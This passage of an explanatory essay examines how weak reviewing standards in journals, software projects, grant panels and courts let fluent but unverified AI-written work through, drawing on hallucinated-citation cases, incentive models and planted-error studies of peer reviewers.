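# How weak acceptance standards let plausible but unchecked AI output through

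## What do reviewers check before they accept a piece of work?

Journals, software projects, research funders and courts must decide what to accept without being able to verify everything they receive. Their acceptance standard is whatever a submission must satisfy in practice before an editor publishes it, a maintainer merges it, a funder pays for it or a judge relies on it. A submitter sends in the work and is responsible for it. A reviewer (a person, or lately sometimes a piece of software) decides whether to accept it or advises whoever does, checking part of the work and trusting the rest. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write fluent prose or code on request, are very good at producing the part that reviewers tend to look at.

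*Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes a paper on mental health after bowel diversion surgery in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist. Neither the author, the reviewers nor the journal, Springer Nature's *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, noticed before publication. Jessica Waite, a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, discovered the problem after a colleague asked for help finding two of the references. Waite opened the journal issues where the two articles should have been, found different articles there, and then searched for the other references. The author, who had used AI among other tools while drafting, told Retraction Watch that she had submitted the wrong draft, and that she had kept some references in her drafts to verify later in case they were real but hard to find.

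### Four decisions

When researchers submit a paper to a journal or conference, a few other researchers, usually unpaid, review it and advise the editor or chairs who decide whether to publish it. These reviewers have little time. In *Scientific sinkhole*, a 2023 survey, the median first review of a journal manuscript took four hours. The organisers of ICML (2026), a large machine-learning conference, aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers in a four-week reviewing period.

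ICML reviewers give separate scores for soundness, presentation, significance and originality, so a paper earns marks for good writing in itself. They also rate their confidence from one to five. The three lower levels include an admission that the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics or other details, and level three still counts as "fairly confident". A reviewer can therefore recommend acceptance within the rules without having worked through the proofs, although the instructions say that judging a paper's claims may involve verifying proofs and that this is often the slowest part of the job. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material, which often contains the full proofs and experimental details.

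References get even less attention. They are supposed to show that the authors have read the earlier work, according to a Fortune (2026) article on false citations at NeurIPS, but few reviewers test that. In a survey for *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 76.7% of the 30 researchers who answered as reviewers said they do not thoroughly check references. The sample is small, but the habit is older than LLMs. In *Ref checking*, a 2008 discussion on the blog Crooked Timber, one academic doubted that a few iffy references would change their mind about the worth of a piece. Reviewers also have a practical reason not to check, since a paper may have 30 to 50 references and checking them by hand is slow. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious ones. Conferences leave this work to submitters, as NeurIPS (2026) does in the rules for its evaluations and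 datasets track, which make authors responsible for verifying their citations.

More time would presumably help, but reviewers have less of it to give. Bogner and Verdecchia (2026), in *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, asked 120 researchers who review papers what stops them from reviewing better. Of these, 110 named workload and 64 said that the papers they get are too far from their expertise. Journals are also finding it harder to recruit reviewers. In one widely used submission system, invitations to review have more than doubled since 2018, while the share that researchers accept has fallen from 43% to 22%, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026).

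A pull request is a proposed change to a software project. On most open-source projects, anyone may submit one, and a maintainer, a person responsible for the project, merges or closes it. Maintainers are often volunteers and have no deadline, so a request may wait an hour or a year. The maintainer has to judge whether the change works as described, whether it breaks anything else, and whether the project wants it. Software has an advantage over the other settings because the work can be run. Many projects run an automatic test suite on every pull request, although the tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

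Reviewers take the rest on trust, including that the contributor ran the code, understands it, and saw the problem it is meant to fix. Armin Ronacher, a maintainer whom Willison (2026) quotes, no longer thinks it is safe to assume that the contributor saw the problem. He objects to issue reports (descriptions of a bug, which often come before a pull request) that people have passed through an LLM. These reports contain a real observation, but it is hard to find among confident guesses about root causes. He would rather have the command that the person ran, what they expected, what happened instead, and the exact error or log. He can rerun a command in seconds, whereas a theory about causes takes him an afternoon to check, even when it is wrong.

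A grant application asks for money for work that has not been done yet. A panel of researchers scores it, and the funder's staff or board makes the final decision. At many funders, only two or three panel members read a given application closely, and the others vote after a short discussion. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, summarizes what funders have asked for decades as whether the pursuit is worthwhile, whether the approach is convincing and whether the likely gains are worth the effort. Nobody can look up the answers to these questions. Panels normally take on trust the preliminary results and the applicant's account of what the methods can do, and the real test of the plan comes after the funder has spent the money.

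A court filing comes from a lawyer or from someone who represents themselves. The judge, often with the help of law clerks, decides whether the law and the evidence support what the filing asks for. Court rules give the other side a fixed time to respond, frequently two or three weeks, but the judge usually has no such limit. Judges normally assume that the decisions a lawyer cites exist and are quoted accurately. This assumption is backed by a legal duty, since in US federal civil cases a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. Courts, unlike journals and funders, also have an opponent who gains by finding mistakes, though an opponent without money or a lawyer may not look for them.

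### Signals, checks and catch rates

All four kinds of reviewer rely on proxy signals, which are features such as polish, length or familiar structure that are easy to judge but only weakly related to correctness. A decisive check is a test whose result depends on whether the claim is true. Waite did one when she opened the journal issues. Unchecked output is AI-written material that the submitter has not verified, whether or not it is correct. The catch rate is the share of flawed submissions, or of errors within a submission, that reviewers detect.

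| Setting | Proxy signal | Decisive check | Unchecked output | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | A neatly formatted reference list | Finding the cited article in the journal issue | An LLM-written literature review whose sources the authors never opened | Share of false references in a manuscript that reviewers flag |
| Pull request | Tidy code with a long, assured description | Running the code on the input that used to fail | An LLM-written fix that the contributor never ran | Share of faulty pull requests that maintainers close or send back |
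| Grant application | The familiar sequence of aims, methods and timeline | Recomputing a preliminary result from the raw data | A sample-size calculation pasted from an LLM's answer | Share of applications with a fatal design flaw in which a panel member names the flaw |
| Court filing | Formal legal prose with citations in the usual style | Looking up the cited decision and reading it | An LLM-written brief whose cases the lawyer never looked up | Share of invented cases that the judge or the opponent identifies before the ruling |

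A check settles only a particular claim. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) finds out whether a reference exists by roughly this procedure, which is to try the link, then search the web, then go through the journal's archive. These steps don't show that the article supports the sentence that cites it. Jonathan Dursi wrote on Crooked Timber in 2008 that what matters is whether the reference says what the author attributes to it, and that somebody has to read it to find out.

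Catch rates need similar care, because counting by errors and counting by submissions can give very different results. Suppose a reviewer of the bowel surgery paper had looked up a single reference and reported it as false. That would have been enough to warn the editor. The catch rate would have been one in twelve by errors but 100% by submissions.

Reviewers fall back on proxies mostly because checking the work directly takes a lot of effort. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) separates a paper's novelty and significance from its validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support the claims. A reviewer who knows the field can often form a first view of novelty and significance from the abstract and a figure. Checking validity requires following a long chain of reasoning through methods, data and assumptions, some of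 which the paper leaves out, and every new reader who wants to be sure has to repeat the process.

### Why fluent text can contain false particulars

In pretraining, an LLM learns the distribution of language from a very large body of text. Much of that text follows patterns, such as spelling, grammar and the layout of a reference. Other facts are arbitrary, such as a person's birthday, which can't be worked out from their name. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a capable model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

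Kalai and colleagues base their explanation on a comparison between writing and an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Half the statements are true, half are random plausible errors, and the model's own probabilities are used to sort them. They prove that a pretrained model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the rate at which it mis-sorts, minus two correction terms. Those terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays meet the first condition, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, and they follow no pattern that would help with sorting. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all the training text is true.

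Later training could in principle teach the model to abstain when it lacks the answer. But most tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, so a model that guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains. The same group (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restated this argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Invented details are still avoidable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can abstain, and a model with a search tool can look the fact up. How often users meet an invented detail depends a good deal on which model they use and whether it searched.

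A hallucinated citation is a reference, produced by an LLM, to a work or court decision that does not exist or is seriously misdescribed. Naddaf and Quill analyse one that credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The first author does publish on such interventions, and the other two have written with her. The volume number is plausible for the year, and the page numbers are plausible for the volume. The DOI, the identifier that should lead to the article, begins the way that journal's DOIs do, but it leads nowhere. The citation looks right at a glance because the model has learned the patterns these details follow, so a reader has to look the article up to discover that it does not exist.

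### What good writing used to tell a reviewer

Producing a competent manuscript once took knowledge and weeks of labour, so its existence gave reviewers some evidence of both. Kostakos calls the research paper a proof of work, with reviewers treating clear prose as a proxy for clear thought and thorough description as a proxy for thorough method. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) raises the concern that a hasty study with thin results now arrives with the same clean figures and smooth argument as a serious one, so reviewers lose the hints about effort that a rough draft used to give.

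Those are arguments, and Kostakos admits to citing no sources, but some measurements are also available. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to June 2024 and used the wording of abstracts to estimate which ones had LLM help. Among preprints since 2023, those with more complex writing (longer sentences and longer words) were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue if they were written without LLM help, but less likely if they were written with it. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

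That study uses reviewers' verdicts as its measure, which complicates the usual reading of it. The old cue had stopped working, but reviewers were also rejecting many of the elaborately written papers, so the writing had not simply fooled them. The data also predate stronger models, and a detector that works from abstracts will miss authors who edit heavily.

Hiring shows more clearly how a signal loses its value. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan collects evidence from fifty kinds of submission and emphasizes a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters on a freelancing site. Applicants who used AI got 51% more callbacks, but the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 51%, and employers turned to work history instead. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will similarly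 turn to an author's pedigree and institution. It would be a pity to replace one unfair signal with another. Fluency favoured native English speakers, and after researchers took up LLMs, output rose most among those with Asian names.

### AI-written, unchecked and wrong

Whether AI wrote a piece of work, whether the work is correct and whether anyone has checked it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Much AI-written work is correct. As of late 2026, AI systems have proved major theorems, and when a proof is in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean (a program that verifies every step) checks it more completely than most human proofs are checked. Work by people has always contained unchecked errors. Misspelled author names, wrong years and misdescribed findings were common in reference lists long before LLMs, and 41.5% of the authors Xu and colleagues surveyed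 admit to copying in reference entries without checking them.

Work that mixes human and AI contributions is probably the most common case. In *The cost of AI Over-Gloss*, Gureckis (2026) describes research that people did themselves and then polished with AI well past the historical norm. He considers this neither lazy nor wrong. Polished text still needs checking, though, because an author who knows the results well can sign off on a sentence that misstates them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had an LLM revise essays that people wrote in 2021, using feedback from human readers, and the revisions substantially changed the essays' content and meaning.

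Unchecked work can also be right. After Waite's discovery, the bowel surgery paper's author sent Retraction Watch a new list of 21 references, of which the reporters could verify four, and then a third list of 25, all apparently real. She said the article's claims remained unchanged throughout, and they may well be true. A reader cannot tell from the references, since the list changed twice while the text stayed the same. The journal could not tell either, because it had accepted the paper with 12 invented references and its review did not require anyone to look them up.

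## Why would a weak check favour unchecked work?

The journal that published the bowel surgery paper had a weak check, meaning one with a low catch rate. It caught none of the paper's twelve false references. A venue (a journal, conference or anything else that accepts submissions) with a weak check lets flawed work pass. The damage would stay constant if the mix of submissions did, but LLMs make plausible submissions easy to produce, so flawed ones may arrive in greater numbers. Submitters may also stop looking for their own mistakes, because nobody else is likely to find them and checking brings them no benefit. Each of these effects can occur without the others.

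### What gets through

The table uses made-up numbers. In the first row, a journal receives 800 sound submissions and 200 with a serious flaw, and its reviewers accept all the sound ones and catch 30% of the flawed ones. In the second row, the number of flawed submissions triples. In the third row, it stays tripled, but reviewers catch a much larger share of them.

| Sound submissions | Flawed submissions | Catch rate (by submissions) | Accepted | Flawed among accepted |
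|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 30% | 940 | 140 (15%) |
| 800 | 600 | 30% | 1,220 | 420 (34%) |
| 800 | 600 | 90% | 860 | 60 (7%) |

Reviewers catch the same share of flawed papers in the first two rows, yet the flawed share of published papers more than doubles. The ratio of flawed to sound papers among those accepted is (1 − c)F/S, where c is the catch rate and F and S are the numbers of flawed and sound submissions. If F triples, reviewers must cut the share of flawed papers they miss to a third of its old level to keep that ratio the same. Here that means raising the catch rate from 30% to about 77%.

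The example optimistically assumes that reviewers never reject sound work. If they also rejected 30% of the sound papers, the journal would publish 560 sound papers and 140 flawed ones. That is 20% flawed, the same share as among the original 1,000 submissions, so reviewing would not have improved the mix. If unchecked work were more polished and reviewers judged by polish, they might accept 60% of the sound papers and 80% of the flawed ones. The flawed share would then be 25%, higher than the journal could expect from choosing papers at random.

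There is little sign that peer review has become that weak. Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLM-assisted papers with more elaborate writing or more promotional language were less likely to be published. But that comparison is only among LLM-assisted papers, so it doesn't show whether reviewers accept flawed papers written with an LLM more readily than sound papers written without one.

### Why more of it might arrive

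The effort of writing a manuscript also used to deter many people who had little to report. Ma describes this effort as a rough filter on which peer review depended, and argues that AI has weakened it without making papers correspondingly easier to check. Ma also doubts that better models alone will solve the problem. Paper mills and others who gain from publication counts can keep using less reliable ones.

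Researchers seem to produce more with an LLM. Kusumegi and colleagues dated each author's adoption from the first manuscript in which their detector found signs of LLM help, then compared the author's output before and after with that of similar researchers who had not adopted one. Adoption was associated with increases in output of 36.2%, 52.9% and 59.8% on the three preprint servers they studied, excluding core AI research. They don't claim to have shown causation. Researchers may adopt an LLM during an already productive period, which would inflate the estimate.

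Publishers are also receiving more submissions. According to figures from publishers' reports collected in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and those to Springer Nature rose by over 30% to 3.1 million. These figures don't distinguish sound work from flawed work.

That matters because growth in submissions alone does limited damage. In the example of the journal with 800 sound and 200 flawed submissions, the 30% catch rate could reflect reviewers having time to test 300 randomly chosen submissions decisively. If submissions of both kinds triple and reviewers still test 300, they catch 60 of the 600 flawed papers, and the flawed share of accepted papers rises from 15% to 18%. Further growth cannot push that share above 20%, the flawed share of submissions. It can reach 34% only if a larger share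 of submissions is flawed.

Easier writing could raise or lower the share of good papers, because the difficulty of writing also stopped people who had good results but poor English. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that the increase in papers reached 89% for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, and their figures give no evidence that these scholars' extra papers are weaker than anyone else's.

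### A signal that stopped predicting

Economists call a cue like good writing a costly signal, an idea that comes from Michael Spence's 1973 work on education and jobs. The signal works as long as people with less to offer find it harder to produce. Able applicants then find it worth sending and less able ones don't, so an employer can use it to tell them apart.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested the idea on applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert used an LLM to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before LLMs, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay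 for tailoring because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

After LLMs spread, employers were much less willing to pay for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. This is stronger evidence of a lost signal than the manuscript data, because Galdin and Silbert could see how the work turned out as well as who was hired. The cover-letter study by Cui, Dias and Ye also used Freelancer.com, so this is not independent confirmation of it.

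They then simulated the pre-LLM market without the information from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed those changes. Reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so without written applications employers had little else to judge workers by. Yet the total economic loss was only about 1%, partly because the weaker workers were cheaper, whereas a journal doesn't save money by accepting a flawed paper.

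### When checking does not pay

Now take a submitter with an LLM's draft in hand who is deciding whether to verify it. Verification costs k and, to keep things simple, removes every serious error. Without it the draft contains a serious error with probability e, reviewers catch that error with probability d, and the submitter then loses L. Skipping the check therefore has an expected cost of e·d·L, and it pays whenever

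k > e·d·L.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that verifying a draft takes 8 hours, 40% of unverified drafts contain a serious error, reviewers catch 30% of those drafts, and being caught adds 40 hours of work. Skipping verification then adds 0.4 × 0.3 × 40 = 4.8 hours on average, less than the 8 hours it saves, so a submitter who cares only about hours skips it. Verifying takes less time on average if reviewers catch 90%, which raises the expected extra work to 14.4 hours, or if the catch rate stays at 30% but being caught adds 100 hours, which raises it to 12. With the other numbers unchanged, the choice flips at a catch rate of 50%, or when being caught adds about 67 hours.

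The inequality includes only the effects on the submitter. An undetected error also harms the people who rely on the work, and perhaps the users of models later trained on it. If an undetected error wastes 100 hours of other people's time, an unverified draft wastes 0.4 × 0.7 × 100 = 28 hours on average, which the submitter could have prevented with 8 hours' work.

Better models can improve the published record, at least on average, even if people check less. If e falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a submitter who skips the check loses only 3.6 hours even with a 90% catch rate, so checking becomes less worthwhile. Readers still benefit, because with a 30% catch rate, the chance that an unverified draft contains an error and gets past reviewers drops from 28% to 7%.

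Many real submitters check their work because they want to be right, which the inequality would count as a benefit of checking or as a very large L. Submitters also have to guess d. Planted-error studies estimate something close to it, but few authors will have read them, and someone who believes reviewers are thorough will check their work even if the reviewers aren't. L is small if a journal only rejects papers with errors, since the author can submit elsewhere, but a lawyer caught citing an invented case may face a judge's sanctions.

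### Habits that spread without a plan

Careless habits can spread even if submitters never work out that a weak check favours them. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) is the usual source for this argument. Smaldino and McElreath say the idea was not new, but they turned it into a model. Research habits vary, students learn them from supervisors, and habits that lead to publication help people get jobs and students of their own. A habit that produces more papers therefore spreads, even if every researcher is honest and nobody means to cut corners.

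Their simulation has 100 labs testing hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each lab has an effort level from 1 to 100, and more effort means fewer false positives but slower work. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. At each step, the oldest of ten randomly picked labs closes, and the most successful of ten randomly picked labs founds a new one, which inherits the founding lab's methods with small changes.

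Smaldino and McElreath's formulas show how much a lab can gain by reducing effort. If two labs each detect 80% of true effects, the one working at the starting effort of 75 has a false-positive rate of 5%, and about 36% of its positive results are false. The one working at the minimum effort has a false-positive rate of 67%, and about 88% of its positive results are false. But this second lab starts projects 1.6 times as often, gets far more positive results from them, and publishes nearly nine times as many new findings. When they let effort evolve while holding the ability to detect true effects constant, effort declined and false discoveries multiplied.

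In another version of the simulation, labs also repeated each other's work, and in some runs half of all studies were replications. When a replication failed, the original lab lost 100 times what it gained from a new finding. Effort fell more slowly but still ended near its minimum, because some careless labs avoided failed replications and published more than everyone else.

Smaldino and McElreath (2023) reported in a correction to the paper that, because of a coding error, labs whose replication rate was supposed to evolve had always used the initial rate. They say their conclusions stand. The runs in which half of all studies were replications would not have been affected, since the rate in them never changed. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes an attempt to reproduce the model without the original authors, who joined later to discuss the results.

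Journals in this model publish positive results without checking whether they are true, which is about as weak as an acceptance standard can be, though real reviewers do catch some errors. Smaldino and McElreath also looked at real science, gathering 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. For small effects in the social and behavioural sciences, power averaged 24% and showed no upward trend over about five decades, despite repeated advice to use larger samples. Selection for quick output would produce this pattern, but they accept that the cause can't be determined from the data. Careful habits could in principle spread the same way if venues rewarded them.

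### When reviewers run short of time

So far we have treated the catch rate as fixed. It presumably depends on how much time reviewers have and what they gain from using that time well, and three models from 2026 include these factors. None of them uses numbers from a real venue, so they can show how a decline might happen and what it would depend on, but not whether a given journal or conference is in decline.

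You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, start from what they call verification pressure:

Λ = RC/B.

R is the number of claims that arrive in a given period, C is the hours needed to get evidence about one claim divided by how decisive that evidence is, and B is the amount of such checking the community can do in that period. A ten-hour proof check that settles the matter has a C of 10, while a four-hour simulation that is one-fifth as decisive has a C of 20. Reviewers verify a submission with probability q = min(1, 1/Λ), so they verify everything while Λ is at most 1, and a quarter of submissions when Λ is 4.

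A verified paper gets a score equal to its true value. Otherwise reviewers judge it by proxy signals, which adds a random error. Let r be the variance of that error divided by the variance of true value across submissions. You and colleagues derive the correlation between score and true value as

ρ = (1 + (1 − q)²r)^(−1/2).

With Λ = 4 and r = 1, q is 0.25 and the correlation is exactly 0.8. That would be a good result for a review process that skips three-quarters of the checking.

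The squared term looks wrong for the process they describe. They say reviewers either verify a paper or judge it by proxy, but their equation for the score takes a weighted average of the two, as if reviewers verified a quarter of every paper and judged the rest by proxy. Averaging multiplies the error in each score by (1 − q), and so its variance by (1 − q)². If instead each score has either the full error or none, the variance of the error across all papers is multiplied by (1 − q). The correlation then becomes (1 + (1 − q)r)^(−1/2), or about 0.76 in the example. Their proof starts from the averaged equation, and their discussion of limitations does not mention the difference.

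A drop from 0.80 to 0.76 is small, and under both formulas less verification weakens the link between score and truth. The formulas differ more on how much checking is enough. To reach a correlation of 0.9 when r = 1, reviewers must verify about 52% of papers under the published formula and about 77% under the either-or version.

The second half of the model concerns authors. A researcher devotes a share t of their effort to getting things right and the rest to looking good, and chooses t to maximize f(t) + (1 − q)γ(1 − t). Here f is the payoff from sound work, which rises with t but at a diminishing rate, and γ is how well polishing works on reviewers who don't verify. Effort on truth falls to zero when

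(1 − q)γ ≥ f′(0),

that is, when polishing pays at least as well as the very first bit of honest work. Suppose f(t) = 2t − t², so that f′(0) = 2, and keep q at 0.25. If γ is 1, the researcher puts 62.5% of their effort into truth. If better writing tools raise γ to 3, the left side is 2.25 and they put in none. Some effort on truth would pay again once reviewers verified more than a third of papers.

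Neither r nor the venue's reputation appears in this condition. You et al. reasonably warn that a prestigious venue may have faced little verification pressure, and could be close to collapse while its decisions still look reliable. But they go too far in calling collapse a mathematical inevitability if reviewing capacity stays fixed while submissions and the ease of imitation grow exponentially. Since 1 − q cannot exceed 1, extra submissions cannot cause a collapse as long as γ stays below f′(0). The inevitability comes from assuming that γ grows without limit. The payoff also omits the penalty for getting caught, the L of the earlier inequality.

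As a remedy, You and Cao propose having AI run code and test claims instead of writing reviews or predicting scores. They list an affiliation with CSPaper, which makes AI reviewing tools, so they have an interest in the subject, although readers can check the algebra. They also suggest estimating r by rerunning a set of published experiments under standard conditions, then comparing how much the new results vary between papers with how far they differ from the reported ones.

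### Two places to settle

In that model, authors respond to reviewers but reviewers don't respond to authors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets each side adapt to the other. Authors choose between work designed to be accepted and riskier exploratory work. Reviewers choose between assessing carefully and relying on proxies for quality. On each side, the more rewarding choice becomes more common.

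In their illustration, acceptance is worth 1, and acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 to produce while exploratory work costs 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented work and 65% of exploratory work, and reviewers who go by proxies have the opposite rates. If every reviewer is careful, exploratory work earns 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 and acceptance-oriented work earns 0.35. If every reviewer goes by proxies, exploratory work earns 0.25 and acceptance-oriented work earns 0.55. Acceptance-oriented work becomes the better choice once proxy reviews exceed a quarter of the total. This threshold is well below half because acceptance-oriented work costs less to produce.

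Reviewers' incentives also change. Liu and colleagues assume that acceptance-oriented work adds to the reviewing load, so proxies save more time as such work spreads. In the illustration, proxies become the better choice for a reviewer once more than half of authors produce acceptance-oriented work.

A venue with these numbers can settle into one of two stable states: either reviewers are careful and authors explore, or reviewers use proxies and authors write to satisfy those proxies. Which state it reaches depends on where it starts and how quickly each side adjusts. Two stable states exist only if authors prefer exploratory work when all reviews are careful and acceptance-oriented work when none are, and reviewers prefer careful review when all authors explore and proxies when none do. When Liu and colleagues removed the effect of authors on reviewers' incentives, the proxy-based state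 disappeared in their tests.

Once a venue is in the bad state, no individual gains by changing their behaviour alone. An author who switches to exploratory work meets reviewers who don't reward it, and a reviewer who switches to careful reading faces a heavy workload. Small reforms can therefore fail entirely. In the illustration, outside auditors would have to assess more than 75% of submissions carefully to guarantee a recovery from any starting mix. A temporary reward for careful reviewers can also work, but only if it lasts until enough authors and reviewers have switched for the good state to sustain itself.

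The good state can also break down if authors can produce two acceptance-oriented papers in the time that one exploratory paper takes. Even if every review is careful, the pair earns 2 × (0.45 − 0.1) = 0.70, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory paper, so authors start to switch. This assumes the venue doesn't limit how many papers it accepts.

Counting publications would not distinguish the two states, since the venue accepts 65% of submissions in both. Liu and colleagues put the scientific value of accepted work at 0.65 per submission in the good state and 0.39 in the bad one. That gap depends on their assumption that an accepted acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an accepted exploratory one. If it were worth 1.2 times as much, the "bad" state would be better, even if everyone behaved the same way. Acceptance-oriented work is also not necessarily unchecked or wrong,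 since a careful author can write with reviewers in mind. Liu and colleagues present the result as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast for any particular conference.

### What an editor can no longer infer

Achim finds a problem even when the editor makes the best possible decisions and the number of researchers stays fixed. Only the researcher knows how good a project is, but the editor can see its scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive the submission is, and uses that to decide how deeply reviewers should examine it. Scope helps the editor tell stronger researchers from weaker ones because weaker researchers find it too hard to imitate an ambitious project.

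Suppose a weaker researcher gains 10 units more from the review given to an ambitious project than from the review given to a modest one, and expanding a modest project to match takes effort equivalent to 12 units. The researcher keeps the project modest. If AI cuts that effort to 3 units, imitating an ambitious project becomes worthwhile. The editor can demand far more scope from ambitious projects, but reviewers then have to examine all of it. Achim proves that preserving a fixed advantage for ambitious projects in review eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. The alternative is to make the two kinds of review more alike, which moves scrutiny away from the projects where it would establish most.

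Reviewers in the model volunteer less time as each hour of it establishes less knowledge. Past some level of technology, both reviewer time and the total amount of verified knowledge stop growing and may decline, though Achim needs extra conditions to prove a continuing decline. Society could still be better off overall, because research now takes fewer resources.

The result depends on AI making research easier to produce but no easier to review. That assumption fits less well than it did a few years ago, because proof checkers can now verify AI-written mathematics. Achim shows that better checking tools raise both reviewer time and verified knowledge. Better information about quality before review has the same effect. If the editor could observe quality directly, weaker researchers would gain nothing by imitating stronger ones, and making research easier to produce would never reduce what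 reviewers verify.

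## How many errors do human peer reviewers find?

An author's incentive to check a paper depends partly on how likely reviewers are to notice a mistake. Medical journals began to measure this in the 1990s with planted-error studies, in which researchers insert known errors into a manuscript, send it to reviewers and count how many errors each reviewer reports. In the best-known of these studies, the average reviewer found between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

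### Planted errors

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fictitious manuscript with ten major errors. The 203 who reviewed it found about a third of them, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Even so, of the 199 who made a recommendation, 117 (59%) said to reject the paper, 67 to revise it and 15 to accept it.

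The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ* sent 420 of its reviewers a paper to which they had added eight weaknesses. The reviewers who replied commented on an average of two. The study mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they sign their reports or when they don't know who wrote the paper, and neither significantly changed the number of weaknesses they found.

The largest of these studies, by Sara Schroter and colleagues, also took place at the *BMJ*. They altered three reports of randomised trials so that each had nine major and five minor errors, then sent them to 607 reviewers. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. On average, they found 2.58 to 3.05 of the major errors (29% to 34%) and 0.85 to 1.09 of the minor ones, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022). These counts probably understate what reviewers noticed, because some recommended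 rejection without listing every problem. This is sensible, and *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) advises reviewers who find a fatal flaw to describe it and stop.

The figure was much lower in an experiment at a major machine-learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) takes this result from a survey of peer-review research by Nihar Shah, one of its co-authors. The experiment shows that a flaw can get past nearly every reviewer. It doesn't show that machine-learning reviewers are twenty times worse than medical ones, because the result depends heavily on how hard the flaw was to see.

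### What training changed

Schroter's team also tested training by randomly assigning reviewers to a face-to-face workshop, a self-taught package or no training. On the next paper, trained reviewers found about three major errors and untrained ones about two. Six months later, on the third paper, the advantage had disappeared. This may be why later accounts of the trial disagree. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a modest improvement, while Houghton describes no significant one.

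*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of randomised trials at medical journals. Training did not measurably improve reviewers' reports, although the results varied a lot between trials. Telling reviewers that others would learn their names improved the reports very little, by 0.14 standard deviations, and made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection. Adding a reviewer to check the statistics produced the clearest gain, improving the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations, but the evidence comes from 105 manuscripts at one Spanish journal.

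Most of these trials measured quality with rating scales and did not count errors. Nor did an experiment at ICML 2020, described in AIhub's *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer review process* (2020), in which the organisers selected and mentored novice reviewers. The area chairs, who oversee reviewers, judged that 30% of the novices' reviews exceeded expectations, compared with 14% of those from the main pool. Either the mentoring or the selection may explain the difference, and the area chairs may have rewarded qualities other than finding mistakes.

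### What a specific checklist does

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) gave reviewers a much narrower task. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial, and gave each a short training module, one manuscript and an online tool called COBPeer. The tool covers eight items from CONSORT, the standard reporting guideline for such trials, including how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and what harms they observed. For a ninth item, the user compares the paper's main outcome with the one in the trial's public registration.

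The manuscripts were real submissions that journals later published, so the gaps in them occurred naturally. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers supplied the correct answers. Chauvin and colleagues compared the COBPeer users with the journals' own reviewers. For each manuscript, they pooled the comments of all first-round reviewers, an average of 2.5 people.

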